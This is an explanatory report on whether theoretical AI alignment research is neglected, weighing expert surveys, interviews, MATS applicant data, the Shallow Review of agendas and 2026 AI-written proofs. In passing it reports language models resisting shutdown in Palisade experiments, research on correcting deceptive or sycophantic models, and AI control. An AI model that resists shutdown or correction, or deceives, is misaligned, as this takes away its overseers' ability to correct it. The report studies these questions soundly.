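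On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model. About 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only about a fifth are counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by other means.

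These results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the $10 million in the tractability question would pay for between 900 and 9,000 such results. Probably no respondent in early 2025 had anything close to that number in mind.

To see how much this could matter for the ranking, suppose that an area's tractability score were 4, meaning that its raters agreed on average that $10 million would bring significant progress, and that every other score stayed the same. These ratings are hypothetical and only illustrate which areas have the most to gain.

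| Area | Actual rank | Rank with a tractability of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 15 (tied) |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 24 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 31 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 27 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 35 |
| Causal incentives | 71 | 55 |
| Double descent | 74 | 73 (tied) |

If proofs became faster to produce, most of the theory category would move into the top half of the ranking. Double descent would hardly move, because its raters doubted its importance and faster proofs would not address that doubt.

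AI also speeds up empirical work, so the other scores would change too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that each try to correct one fault in a model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Many of these faults have public benchmarks, so the agents can test whether a correction worked. The paper gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is much harder to supervise. AI assistance might therefore raise the tractability of the already popular areas at least as much as that of theory, and leave the order largely unchanged.

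### Where alignment theory is unlike a list of open problems

Whether theory has become more tractable depends on how much of it consists of proving things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, for which experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, for which they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while working out what a result implies for the safety of a future system is a fuzzy one. The paper argues that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI agents that learn from such judgements could produce work that convinces reviewers but is wrong.

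Alignment theory contains both kinds of task. A good example of a crisp one is to prove or disprove the conjecture in ARC's *A computational no coincidence principle*, posted in February 2025. The conjecture is roughly that if a circuit has a sufficiently surprising property, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check. ARC's researchers wrote that their belief in their whole agenda depends partly on this conjecture, so a proof or disproof would help them decide what to do next. AI systems now often settle questions of this sort.

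Embedded agency is further from that form. Much of the work is to find a mathematical description of an agent that is part of its own environment, and there may be no theorem to prove until someone finds a good description. Formal verification is in between. A proof checker can confirm that a system meets a written specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification captures what they mean by "safe".

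Results on open-ended research suggest that this distinction still mattered in mid-2026. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days, computing equipment and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the agents' work at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other weaknesses, the agents misjudged what was worth publishing, were bad at abandoning failed approaches and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs. The experiment covered only two questions, neither chosen to represent alignment theory, but theorists need the same kinds of judgement.

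Fewer reports come from theorists. In March 2026, someone asked in the LessWrong thread *AI for agent foundations etc* how useful AI was for that field. A researcher in the field replied that models were good at finding known facts and could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, but were "almost always useless" for anything new. The reply came some months before the main wave of AI-written proofs, so its assessment of fact-finding and simple proofs is probably out of date, and its assessment of new work may be too.

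A later example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a LessWrong post from October about people who sabotage themselves. It models a person as a series of players, one for each point in time, who can end up in an arrangement that is bad for all of them. The author developed the mathematics with "substantial AI assistance", on a training programme and with a human mentor. The project began with an informal question and the author used AI for the formal part, which suggests a division of labour, but one post cannot show how common this is or how much time it saved.

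Proofs that nobody understands are also less useful in some areas than in others. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by anyone yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson still expects mathematicians to use the ideas once they understand them. An engineer who wants to know whether a system meets its specification might be content with a proof that only a computer can follow, but someone who works on embedded agency mainly wants a clearer idea of what an agent is and would get much less from such a proof.

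The 2025 tractability scores are probably now too low for problems that researchers can already state precisely, although this is an inference and not a finding of any of these works. Such problems include parts of formal verification, verifiable architectures and causal incentives, as well as individual conjectures in other areas. The scores for embedded agency and eliciting latent knowledge may be less outdated, because much of the difficulty in those areas is in finding the right formulation. Some insiders are optimistic even so. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director announced a six-month push in 2026 on its core agenda of finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. The director called it an ambitious bet, was excited about its chances and expected ARC to grow rapidly.

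Bowkis and colleagues also count deciding which research directions to pursue, and how to divide resources between them, among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. They point out that whole scientific fields have got this wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carried light. IAPS asked its 53 experts for this kind of judgement, and AI's success at proving theorems does not make it easier to check whether the experts were right.

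## What have interviews and smaller polls added?

AE Studio and IAPS mostly collected ratings, which show what researchers prefer but give little idea why, whereas interviewers can ask for reasons. In 2023 and 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts open-ended questions. MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, has twice asked organisations what kinds of people they need, and has also released figures on what its applicants want to work on.

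### How the FAR AI interviews worked

McLean conducted his interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, and FAR AI, a research non-profit, published his account in May 2024 as *Big Picture AI Safety*. He asked everyone roughly the same questions, two of which concerned neglected research. He asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and whether the AI safety community had made or was making any big mistakes. He told people to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others.

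McLean chose interviewees for their seniority and for a range of opinions and backgrounds, but also for how easily he could reach them. One of them, Adam Gleave, founded FAR AI. McLean approached several MIRI staff, but none was available, which he considered a particular problem because many of the interviewees criticised MIRI. He changed the wording of his questions as he went along, and people understood them differently. He also counted only those who raised a theme themselves, so "nine respondents" means at least nine.

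### Which directions the interviewees favoured

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, had the most support, with six votes for and two against. Four people chose black-box evaluations, which test a model only by its outward behaviour, and four chose research to help governments and others govern AI. Two chose methods for keeping a dangerous system under control whatever its goals are.

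No theoretical programme received a counted vote, but McLean lists two among the "honorable mentions", singular learning theory and shard theory. Singular learning theory uses geometry to explain how neural networks learn. Shard theory holds that training gives a system many small values that different situations activate. McLean puts eliciting latent knowledge under black-box evaluations, whereas the IAPS survey put it under interpretability, so support for this problem, which began as a theoretical one, can count towards either category.

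Some interviewees gave conceptual reasons for favouring research that was not itself conceptual. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought interpretability essential because a developer can change a training process in many ways without knowing whether a given change makes a deceptive model more or less likely. Ajeya Cotra objected that interpretability had no traction and "no good definition". Conceptual work could supply a definition, but Cotra took the lack of one as a reason to favour black-box evaluations. She and Ryan Greenblatt both wanted the field to do more work on these evaluations relative to interpretability. This is one of the few claims in the interviews about how to divide effort, because McLean had asked which direction was best, not which needed more people.

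Four interviewees thought almost anything that improves society's understanding of the problem is worth doing, but this was only limited support for theory. Richard Ngo's example of good fundamental research was Epoch AI, which gathers data on trends in AI. He contrasted it with Open Philanthropy reports that he found too high-level to be robust.

### Too much theory, or the wrong theory?

Nine of the 17 said the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, which was the most common complaint about its past. They mainly meant the case for AI risk in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Someone can think that case is poorly tested and still want more theoretical research, perhaps to replace it with a better one.

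Alex Turner's criticism of Bostrom shows how close conceptual and empirical work can be. Bostrom had warned against using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to align a very capable AI. He expected the system to try to maximise its reward and so end up tampering with the reward signal. Turner replied that some systems might do this, but that nothing in reinforcement learning makes them do so. He wanted people to look for ways to test such theories, but his own objection is conceptual because it depends on separating the signal that shapes a system from the goal the system ends up with.

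Only four interviewees extended the complaint to research, and McLean says they were mostly thinking of past work. Two criticised MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agents such as AIXI, a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power. Adrià Garriga-Alonso included present projects, predicting that "the current ones will go the same way". He named John Wentworth's research programmes, parts of singular learning theory, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents can learn about a world too complex for them to model fully.

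McLean reports nobody who thought the field had done too little theory. Gleave came nearest, agreeing that the field should be more empirical but warning that it could go too far. Hubinger defended MIRI's record by saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when it did its most theoretical work. He added that the best work now "is all empirical", so his defence does not support doing more theory. People at MIRI might have offered a stronger defence.

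These answers contradict the idea that theory has always had too little attention. They are weaker evidence about the present, because theory can get too much attention while the field is small and too little once most newcomers run experiments. Hubinger's argument also depends on which tools researchers have. Since he made it, language models have become much better subjects for experiments, but also much better at proofs.

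Part of the disagreement may stem from different expectations about what future AI will look like. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would have concentrated on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can run experiments on a design that does not exist yet. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and suspected that language models would prove a similarly poor guide. If he is right, experiments on today's models will be less informative about later ones, and work that assumes no particular design becomes relatively more valuable. But not everyone who had doubts about language models was enthusiastic about theory. Gleave doubted that language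 models could reach human level just by getting bigger, but still found long, abstract investigations unpersuasive.

### What MATS applicants want to work on

In 2024, MATS applicants and prospective mentors ranked theory below more practical kinds of research, much as AE Studio's respondents did. However, theory was the second most popular of five research tracks among the 2,203 applicants to the summer 2026 programme, who could choose as many tracks as they liked. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 76% chose the empirical track and 31% chose theory.

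| | Ticked "Empirical" | Ticked "Theory" |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached the last stage | 638 (38% of applicants) | 229 (33%) |
| Made at least one mentor group's ranked list | 147 (23% of those at the last stage) | 75 (33%) |
| Received an offer | 107 (73% of those on a list) | 36 (48%) |

Ticking a track shows interest but not priority, so most applicants could still put theory last. The columns also overlap, since at least 167 people ticked both theory and empirical work. Only 126 people received offers, so at least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants must also have ticked the empirical track. At most 19 offers therefore went to people who ticked theory but not empirical work.

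Overall, 5.2% of applicants who ticked theory received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who ticked empirical work. Theory applicants were more likely than the others to get onto mentors' lists, but less likely to receive an offer once listed. Theory mentors may have had more good candidates than places. The overlap makes this hard to check, since an empirical mentor may have ranked a given theory applicant.

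MATS describes a broad theory track for its autumn 2026 programme, covering agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of interpretability and the welfare of AI systems. One group works on better methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, and another studies what it takes for a being to matter morally. Interpretability, which featured in 52% of presentations by MATS scholars in the winter of 2023–24, can therefore count as theory or as something else. An agent foundations mentor on the track looks for both philosophical and mathematical skill, but could accept somebody with great depth in only one. If the summer track was as broad, the 687 people who ticked "Theory" may have had different kinds of work in mind.

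### Whether organisations want people with new ideas

Employers had different priorities from applicants. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about what kinds of staff AI safety needed. They divided researchers into "Connectors", who develop original ideas that link theory with experiments, "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "Amplifiers", who are best at managing people and projects.

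Few organisations wanted Connectors, although most would have made an exception for one with a strong record. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, so it has little use for someone with a different idea. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted people to run their backlog of experiments. Funders preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative ones. Academics valued Connectors more highly, because they wanted research that linked current models to older ideas in AI.

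Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, and yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" who "don't actually have very good ideas". Yet the same report describes training Connectors as highly neglected in the wider labour market, because nobody has a reliable way to produce them.

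The low demand for Connectors doesn't show that demand for theorists is low, because most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves. Hubinger and Turner are two of the report's four examples of Connectors, and in McLean's interviews one called for empirical work and the other for fewer untested arguments. The report also defines technical AI safety as research that mainly studies the current kind of AI, and within theory it favours approaches with a strong basis in experiments. Much of agent foundations falls outside that definition, so the report's interviews are poor evidence of how many organisations would hire someone to do it.

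A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Talent needs in technical AI safety* objected to this definition. The commenter granted that research on current systems was more tractable than theory and had more money and people, but called it "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The commenter wanted to move substantial resources from such research to promising newcomers who would tackle the core difficulties independently. Another participant replied that no topic is well lit until somebody builds a light, and that useful research often starts when someone tries something simple and gets a surprising result. The commenter's proposal is a much more direct claim that theory is neglected than anything McLean reports from his interviews, but it was volunteered in a comment thread. The commenter also guessed that a substantial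 minority of alignment researchers would agree that there are few or no easy empirical routes to the important problems, which a poll could test with a single question.

Ryan Kidd, one of the report's co-authors, takes a position in between in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. Kidd does not want empirical work on existing directions to exclude proposals for new ones, but observes that new directions often emerge while people work on old ones.

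In the last three months of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still mainly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent pattern. MATS does not give the size of the majority, and it calls its findings a synthesis of impressions. It had also redefined Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. A new paradigm can be experimental, so the prediction is clearer evidence of future demand for original thinkers than for theory.

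Organisations may also find it hard to act on their own prediction, and those that believe the field needs new ideas may still turn away almost everyone who offers one. They have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hire people who need little supervision, preferably on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with them. In 2024, interviewees thought recognising a good Connector usually took several experts weeks of conversation. In 2025, some thought even a three-month project was often too short to tell who could work independently.

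### Complaints that ratings cannot capture

Eight of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too insular, and four thought that too many people adopted the views of a few leaders. Respondents to AE Studio's survey made both complaints in their open answers. The survey's ratings could not have captured either complaint, because respondents rated individual research directions, such as interpretability or theory, rather than the field as a whole.

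Deference could also distort the ratings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes research as gathering in a few small clusters. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who blames the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. If he is right, interpretability's high ratings partly reflect the opinions of a small group. McLean tried to guard against deference by asking people for their own views, but one of his interviewees, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. The article's support for the interviews is not fully independent, since it also quotes two of McLean's interviewees, Gleave and David Krueger.

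People who agreed that the field was insular wanted different remedies. Two wanted more contact with universities, partly because work that appears only on forums gets less peer review. Two others wanted more input from other disciplines. One, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argued that many AI safety researchers misunderstand norms and values because they do not consult social scientists. In her view, these researchers tend to assume a fixed, shared set of "human values", whereas people continually create and change norms through how they behave towards one another. For example, a sign requiring masks may stay up long after everybody has stopped expecting visitors to wear them.

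If Hadfield is right, researchers need a better account of what they are aligning AI with before they can test whether they have succeeded. Developing that account is conceptual work, although her own project at the time consisted of reinforcement learning experiments, and she might well have given "theory work" a low rating.

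## How are the annual reviews of research agendas made, and what do they say about theory?

The yearly Shallow Review is the main public record of what alignment researchers work on. Its editors call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the areas and spend only an hour or two on each.

### From one overview to a yearly list

In 2022, Thomas Larsen published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which has a table listing each research group's problem, approach and rough size. Truthful AI, for example, had about ten people on one project, creating standards and datasets to test whether models are truthful. An older yearly series by a writer called Larks had reviewed alignment papers, mainly to help donors choose between charities.

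In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, technicalities and Stag (2023) wrote that most maps of the field were too old to be much use. "technicalities" is the username of Gavin Leech, of Arb Research. He wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, and that nobody can improve how a field divides its resources without knowing how it divides them now. He included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He had no funding, and warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

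A larger team produced the next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), and also searched conferences and preprints for academic work that never appears on LessWrong. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the editors had a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and spent about two hours on each entry instead of one.

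No fourth edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. That is not late, since the earlier ones came out between late November and the end of December, but one editor has said the team was thinking of updating the list continuously instead. The latest edition therefore describes the field as of November 2025, before the wave of AI-written proofs that may have made some theoretical work much easier.

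### How the editors made the 2025 edition

The editors drafted a list of agendas from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the papers they had already collected. Once they had about 300 links, they wrote software to find more. Their sources were:

- all papers on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a term some academics prefer) in the title or abstract
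- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and all LessWrong posts about AI
- link collections kept by four people who follow the field
- several conference and workshop pages, and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter.

This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model removed those that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The editors set this filter to be cautious, but it still systematically left things out, so they reclassified the remaining links by hand and added many more. They also asked a model to build categories from the papers themselves, but found the results "weren't very good".

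The team then divided about 70 agendas among its members, who split some and merged others. If an agenda had no public output that year, the team usually asked the people involved whether it had missed something. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the 80-page draft. After some editing, the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

The finished review has about 800 links, although the methods section also gives a figure of about 700. The 2024 edition had about 300 and the 2023 edition about 200. The editors say the number rose because they looked harder and the field grew. They estimate that the field grows about 20% a year, which alone would have raised the count from 300 to about 360. Most of the other 440 links probably came from the more thorough search, so the totals are a poor measure of how fast alignment research is growing.

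Even with these checks, errors got through. AE Studio complained in the comments about the entry on its "neglected approaches" programme. The entry's three links led to real work, but all three titles were invented. It also listed a critique that did not exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address. AE Studio suspected that a language model was responsible, and the editors had used models to extract details about papers. The number of outputs was still correct, but the titles would have given readers quite a wrong idea of what the company does.

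### What an entry records

Most entries follow a template, though many leave some fields blank. The entry on guaranteed-safe AI is one of the more complete. It covers attempts to build AI systems whose outputs come with a proof that they meet a safety specification.

| Field | What it records | Entry for guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | How success would make AI safer | For example, a "gatekeeper" lets through only those actions that are provably safe |
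| General approach | The kind of work | Cognitive and engineering |
| Target case | How hard the agenda assumes alignment to be | Worst case |
| Orthodox problems | Which problems, from a standard list, success would help with | Five, including the difficulty of specifying human values |
| Estimated FTEs | Staff, in full-time equivalents | 10–100 |
| Funders | Who pays for it | Five, including the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
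| Critiques | Published objections | Four |
| Outputs | The year's papers and posts | Five |

In the template, an agenda's approach can be engineering, behavioural, cognitive, or "maths/philosophy". The editors define the last as providing concepts for the other approaches, and it is the closest label to conceptual work. They took the approach categories from Richard Ngo and the list of problems from David Dalrymple, who posts as "davidad". They filled in the approach and problem fields with their own best guesses.

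Ngo's scheme also supplied the target case, which is how hard alignment is assumed to be. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning can be trusted and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and can hide their aims from the start. The pessimistic case falls between the two. In 2024, twelve of the fourteen theoretical entries targeted the pessimistic or worst case, whereas the huge effort to improve models by adjusting their outputs targeted the optimistic case. Readers looking at the same staff estimates could therefore disagree about whether theory is neglected because they disagree about how hard alignment will be.

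The staff estimates are often wide ranges, so an agenda that grew from two people to nine would stay at "1–10". Funding information is worse. In 2024 the editors recorded public grants, such as $60,000 for a small agent foundations group and $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents led by Vanessa Kosoy. But AI companies rarely say what they spend on safety, so many of the largest entries had no figure. The editors had hoped to show funders what others had already paid for, but they found this hard and stopped collecting the figures in 2025.

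### Why the theory category got smaller

In 2023 the editors described theory as "Figuring out what we need to figure out, and then doing that" and added that this "used to be all we could do". The category had 18 entries that year, 14 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The editors had moved many of the agendas to other categories, so the drop does not mean that half of them had ended.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
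|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe AI | Theory | Control the thing | Safety by construction |
| Conjecture's partial imitations of human reasoning | Theory | Safety by design | No public output |
| Game theory and cooperation between AI systems | Theory | Theory | Multi-agent first |
| Causal incentives | Theory | Theory | No main entry |
| Shard theory | Theory | Theory | No main entry |
| Natural abstractions | Theory | Theory | Theory |
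| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| ARC's work on explaining networks | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Tiling agents | No main entry | No main entry | Theory |
| Asymptotic guarantees | No main entry | No main entry | Theory |

The categories other than theory changed too. The 2023 edition had four main categories, which AE Studio later borrowed for its survey. In 2024 the editors added "safety by design", for attempts to avoid deep learning. In 2025 they replaced the division between understanding models and controlling them with one between black-box methods, which work from a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which look inside it. They also created a category for evaluations, because there were now so many, and another for work on many interacting AI systems.

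The editors say that agendas also became "less charisma-based and more about solution type". This probably affected theory more than most areas, because many of its early entries each covered one person's programme. The 2023 list, for example, had separate entries for the plans of Kosoy, Dalrymple and Tamsin Leake. In 2024 the only entry that amounted to agent foundations, though it wasn't called that, was for Alex Altair's group, with an estimated two people. The 2025 list had a general entry for agent foundations, which named Altair and seven others.

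Some work left the theory category because the work itself changed. By 2024 the editors described shard theory as "more of an empirical ML agenda", and in 2025 several of its researchers were listed under training methods for language models. Research on causal incentives no longer had its own entry in 2025, but Google DeepMind's list of safety teams included a working group of that name.

The 2025 additions were fairly mathematical. Tiling agents is about whether a self-modifying system can keep its goals. The entry on asymptotic guarantees, or proofs that a safety process works in the limit, mostly covers AISI's research. The editors also added "high-actuation spaces", which uses category theory to describe a system's goals independently of its hardware. This matters if future AI runs on hardware very different from today's chips, because methods that inspect present-day networks might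 then stop working.

Much theoretical and conceptual work has never been in the theory category. Developmental interpretability, which uses singular learning theory to study how networks change during training, has always been listed with the study of existing models. The 2025 category for multi-agent work includes an agenda based on the claim that alignment researchers have made a basic mistake about what human values are. The entry next to it names Gillian Hadfield, who made a similar complaint in the FAR AI interviews. To find out how much conceptual work the field does, a reader would have to read all the entries, not just the headings.

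### Dead ideas and agendas without output

The editors keep a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, which in 2023 contained a lot of theory. It included logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and quantilizers, agents that choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. In *Appendices to the live agendas*, technicalities and Stag (2023) wrote that these ideas "seem to be dead".

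For many of the defunct agendas, however, much of the work continued under another name. Iterated amplification had turned into work on AI-written critiques, and research on limiting an AI system's side effects had turned into "power aversion". The editors also thought that the old idea of a "tool AI", which answers to a user and has no projects of its own, more or less described language models connected to an interface.

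The 2025 graveyard includes about half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, and an effort to build a science of evaluations, neither of which is alignment theory. Conjecture's agenda, which had counted as theory two years earlier, was among those that were active but had no public output. MIRI left the review because by 2024 it had become mainly a policy organisation, and the review does not cover policy. A theoretical agenda can thus disappear from the review because people stopped working on it, or because they published nothing, joined a larger group, changed its name or moved into another field.

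### What the editors say about neglect

The editors have rarely said outright that an area is neglected, and their clearest example is not theoretical. In 2023 they called approaches based on neuroscience and biology "cool but neglected". These include using brain data to steer models and enhancing people to make them better at alignment research. There were plenty of proposals, but the editors could name only two people clearly pursuing them and guessed that serious work would need a billion dollars.

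Stag and technicalities came close to saying the same about corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. They praised a discussion thread on it as extremely good, but complained that none of the people in the thread were working on the problem. They also pointed readers to a "neglected result" by a researcher named Holtman. Their complaint suggests that capable people had useful ideas about theory but were spending their time on something else.

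Leech also thought, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". This is a judgement about what the next researcher should work on, not an estimate of staff numbers. AE Studio's respondents rated interpretability highly a few months later, but AE Studio did not ask them for that judgement.

In 2024 the editors commented mostly on trends. They saw the field continuing to shift from alignment towards control, meaning methods that keep a system safe even if its goals are bad, and people and organisations moving into governance. A commenter had argued that they should not publish the review because its length makes readers think the field has made a lot of progress. The editors disagreed, but warned that "activity is not the same as progress" and said that they do not comment on quality. They also noticed that much of the most interesting work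 had ended up under "miscellaneous", and took this as a sign that their categories were wrong.

The 2025 review has less commentary, because Leech's editorial grew to about 6,000 words and he published it separately, on 7 December 2025, as *AI in 2025: gestalt*. The review ends with an encouraging quotation about theory from Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations and tiling agents. He recalls that for a decade his collaborations tended to drift apart as people's tastes diverged, but in spring 2025 he and his usual colleagues found that their separate explorations had led them to "a shared space". If he is right, parts of agent foundations were making progress that a list of papers would not show. However, he is describing his own circle, and researchers can come to agree on something false.

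### What a list can show about neglect

When an inventory lists an approach, that is good evidence that somebody is working on it. A missing entry is weaker evidence that nobody is, and the editors say that leaving out a paper or a researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

The number of agendas is also a poor guide to the amount of work. An entry can cover one neuroscientist with a few collaborators or the hundreds of people who adjust models' outputs at AI companies. The editors can double the number of agendas in an area by dividing it more finely, as they did with evaluations, even if no more people are working on it.

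The most useful evidence of gaps comes from the review's website, which counts how many agendas address each problem on a fixed list of "orthodox" problems. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six address the problem that a system with a goal has reason to resist correction. Four of those six are in the theory category: agent foundations, tiling agents and two entries on corrigibility. The other two are in the multi-agent category. According to the editors' labels, no mainly experimental agenda would help with corrigibility even if it succeeded, so if the field gave up theory, almost nobody would be working on that problem.

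The labels are open to dispute, however. Researchers at Palisade ran experiments in 2025 in which language models resisted being shut down, which seems clearly relevant to corrigibility. The editors listed the resulting paper under red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make models misbehave) and miscellaneous evaluations, and gave neither agenda the corrigibility label. The list of problems also reflects one view of the field. Someone who doubts that capable systems naturally resist correction would not worry that only six agendas address that problem.

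In a comment on the 2023 edition, one reader proposed looking for gaps with a grid that sorts research by the kind of system it concerns, from a single model to a whole society, and by the stage at which it applies, from design to long-term social effects. The reader considered almost all of the 20 resulting cells interesting and some "severely under-explored". A grid like this can suggest ideas that nobody has had, but a cell may also be empty because no sensible research fits it.

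Deciding which gaps matter takes much longer than listing them. Another commenter had written about three detailed responses to other people's agendas, and each took around 100 hours just to explain the disagreement clearly. At that rate, assessing all 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or three to four years of full-time work, compared with about 140 hours at the editors' pace. The list of published critiques is a poor substitute, because the editors found technical critiques rare and thought they had missed many.

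### Work that is hard to see

The editors admit that, although they try to include early-stage ideas, they mostly include "legible" work that a researcher could already write a paper about. Experiments on language models usually meet this standard from the start, because there is a model, a measurement and a result. Conceptual research often begins with a suspicion that people are asking the wrong question, and finding the right one may take years.

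The editors can miss work at that stage in several ways. They concentrated on papers and blog posts, and mostly left out private Google documents, chat servers and tweets. A philosophy paper about rational choice might not contain any of their search terms, and they would then find it only if its author was already on their list of researchers or someone pointed it out. An agenda also needs a group of papers or people with something in common, so one person with a new question does not easily qualify. The 2023 edition mentions Wei Dai's work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them, only in an appendix of miscellaneous items, and estimates that it occupies less than one full-time person.

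The rules about public output have also become stricter. In 2023 the editors used private correspondence where they could, and gave ARC a normal entry even though they listed its output for the year as "Nothing public". ARC was trying to develop a formal account of heuristic arguments, which support conclusions about a network without proving them. Since 2024 the editors have used only public information, and the 2025 edition moved agendas without public output to a short list at the bottom. Under these later rules, ARC's project would have been easy to overlook in 2023, when it was most conceptual. Its public results came later, and it has had a full entry ever since.

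The editors read every post on the Alignment Forum, where much conceptual work appears, and count a post as an output just as they count a paper, so the reviews are not biased against informal writing. The ten outputs listed for agent foundations in 2025 include a forum essay on whether the subject is really mathematics or science, and a retrospective on a fellowship. A database of journal articles would contain far less of this work. The editors are most likely to miss ideas that nobody has posted anywhere.

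Secrecy hides empirical work as well. In 2023 the evaluation group Apollo Research had an unpublished interpretability agenda, and AI companies do a great deal of safety work that outsiders never see. Nobody knows whether the review misses a larger share of conceptual or of empirical research, so adding a fixed allowance for hidden work to the theory category would be a mistake. But unpublished conceptual work is probably more often unfinished, whereas a company's unpublished experiments are often complete and could be written up if it chose to.

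The reviews also list failures as outputs if they are published. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, had done badly on practical tasks, and the editors listed the report. They also listed a post on serious flaws in a theory of corrigibility and another on obstacles in ARC's agenda. A refutation counts as work once the idea is definite enough to be refuted. But if a researcher spends a year trying out definitions of agency and rejects each one before it is worth posting, the editors have nothing to link to, even though the work may have saved others from the same mistakes.

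## How much do the sample and the wording decide the answer?

AE Studio's respondents rated theory last of four kinds of research, and the experts in the IAPS survey ranked most theoretical areas in the lower half. Different respondents or differently worded questions might have produced different results.

### What share of the field answered

One reader of AE Studio's write-up asked how many alignment researchers there were and what share the survey had reached. Nobody keeps a register, so any answer involves guesswork. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, estimates that technical AI safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations, with growth of 21% a year. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". A commenter noticed that the author's revisions kept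 raising the figures for earlier years, suggested that the current figure was also too low, and estimated the true number at between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that part of the rise came from a new model, which assumes that each organisation has been its present size since the year it was founded.

With one year less growth, the estimate for early 2024, when AE Studio ran its survey, is about 500 people. The survey's 125 respondents would be a quarter of the field, or an eighth if the true number was twice as high. Few opinion polls reach so large a share of the people they describe. But the estimate covers staff at known organisations, whereas AE Studio accepted anyone associated with alignment. Counting only the 93 respondents who qualified for the donation as funded researchers lowers the share to between 9% and 19%.

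The same estimate is little use for judging the IAPS survey, because O'Brien and colleagues invited people who had published on privacy, chip security and many other topics. Many of them would not appear in a count of AI safety staff. It is better to compare the respondents with the 515 people invited, about 10% of whom answered.

### The dispute over AE Studio's respondents

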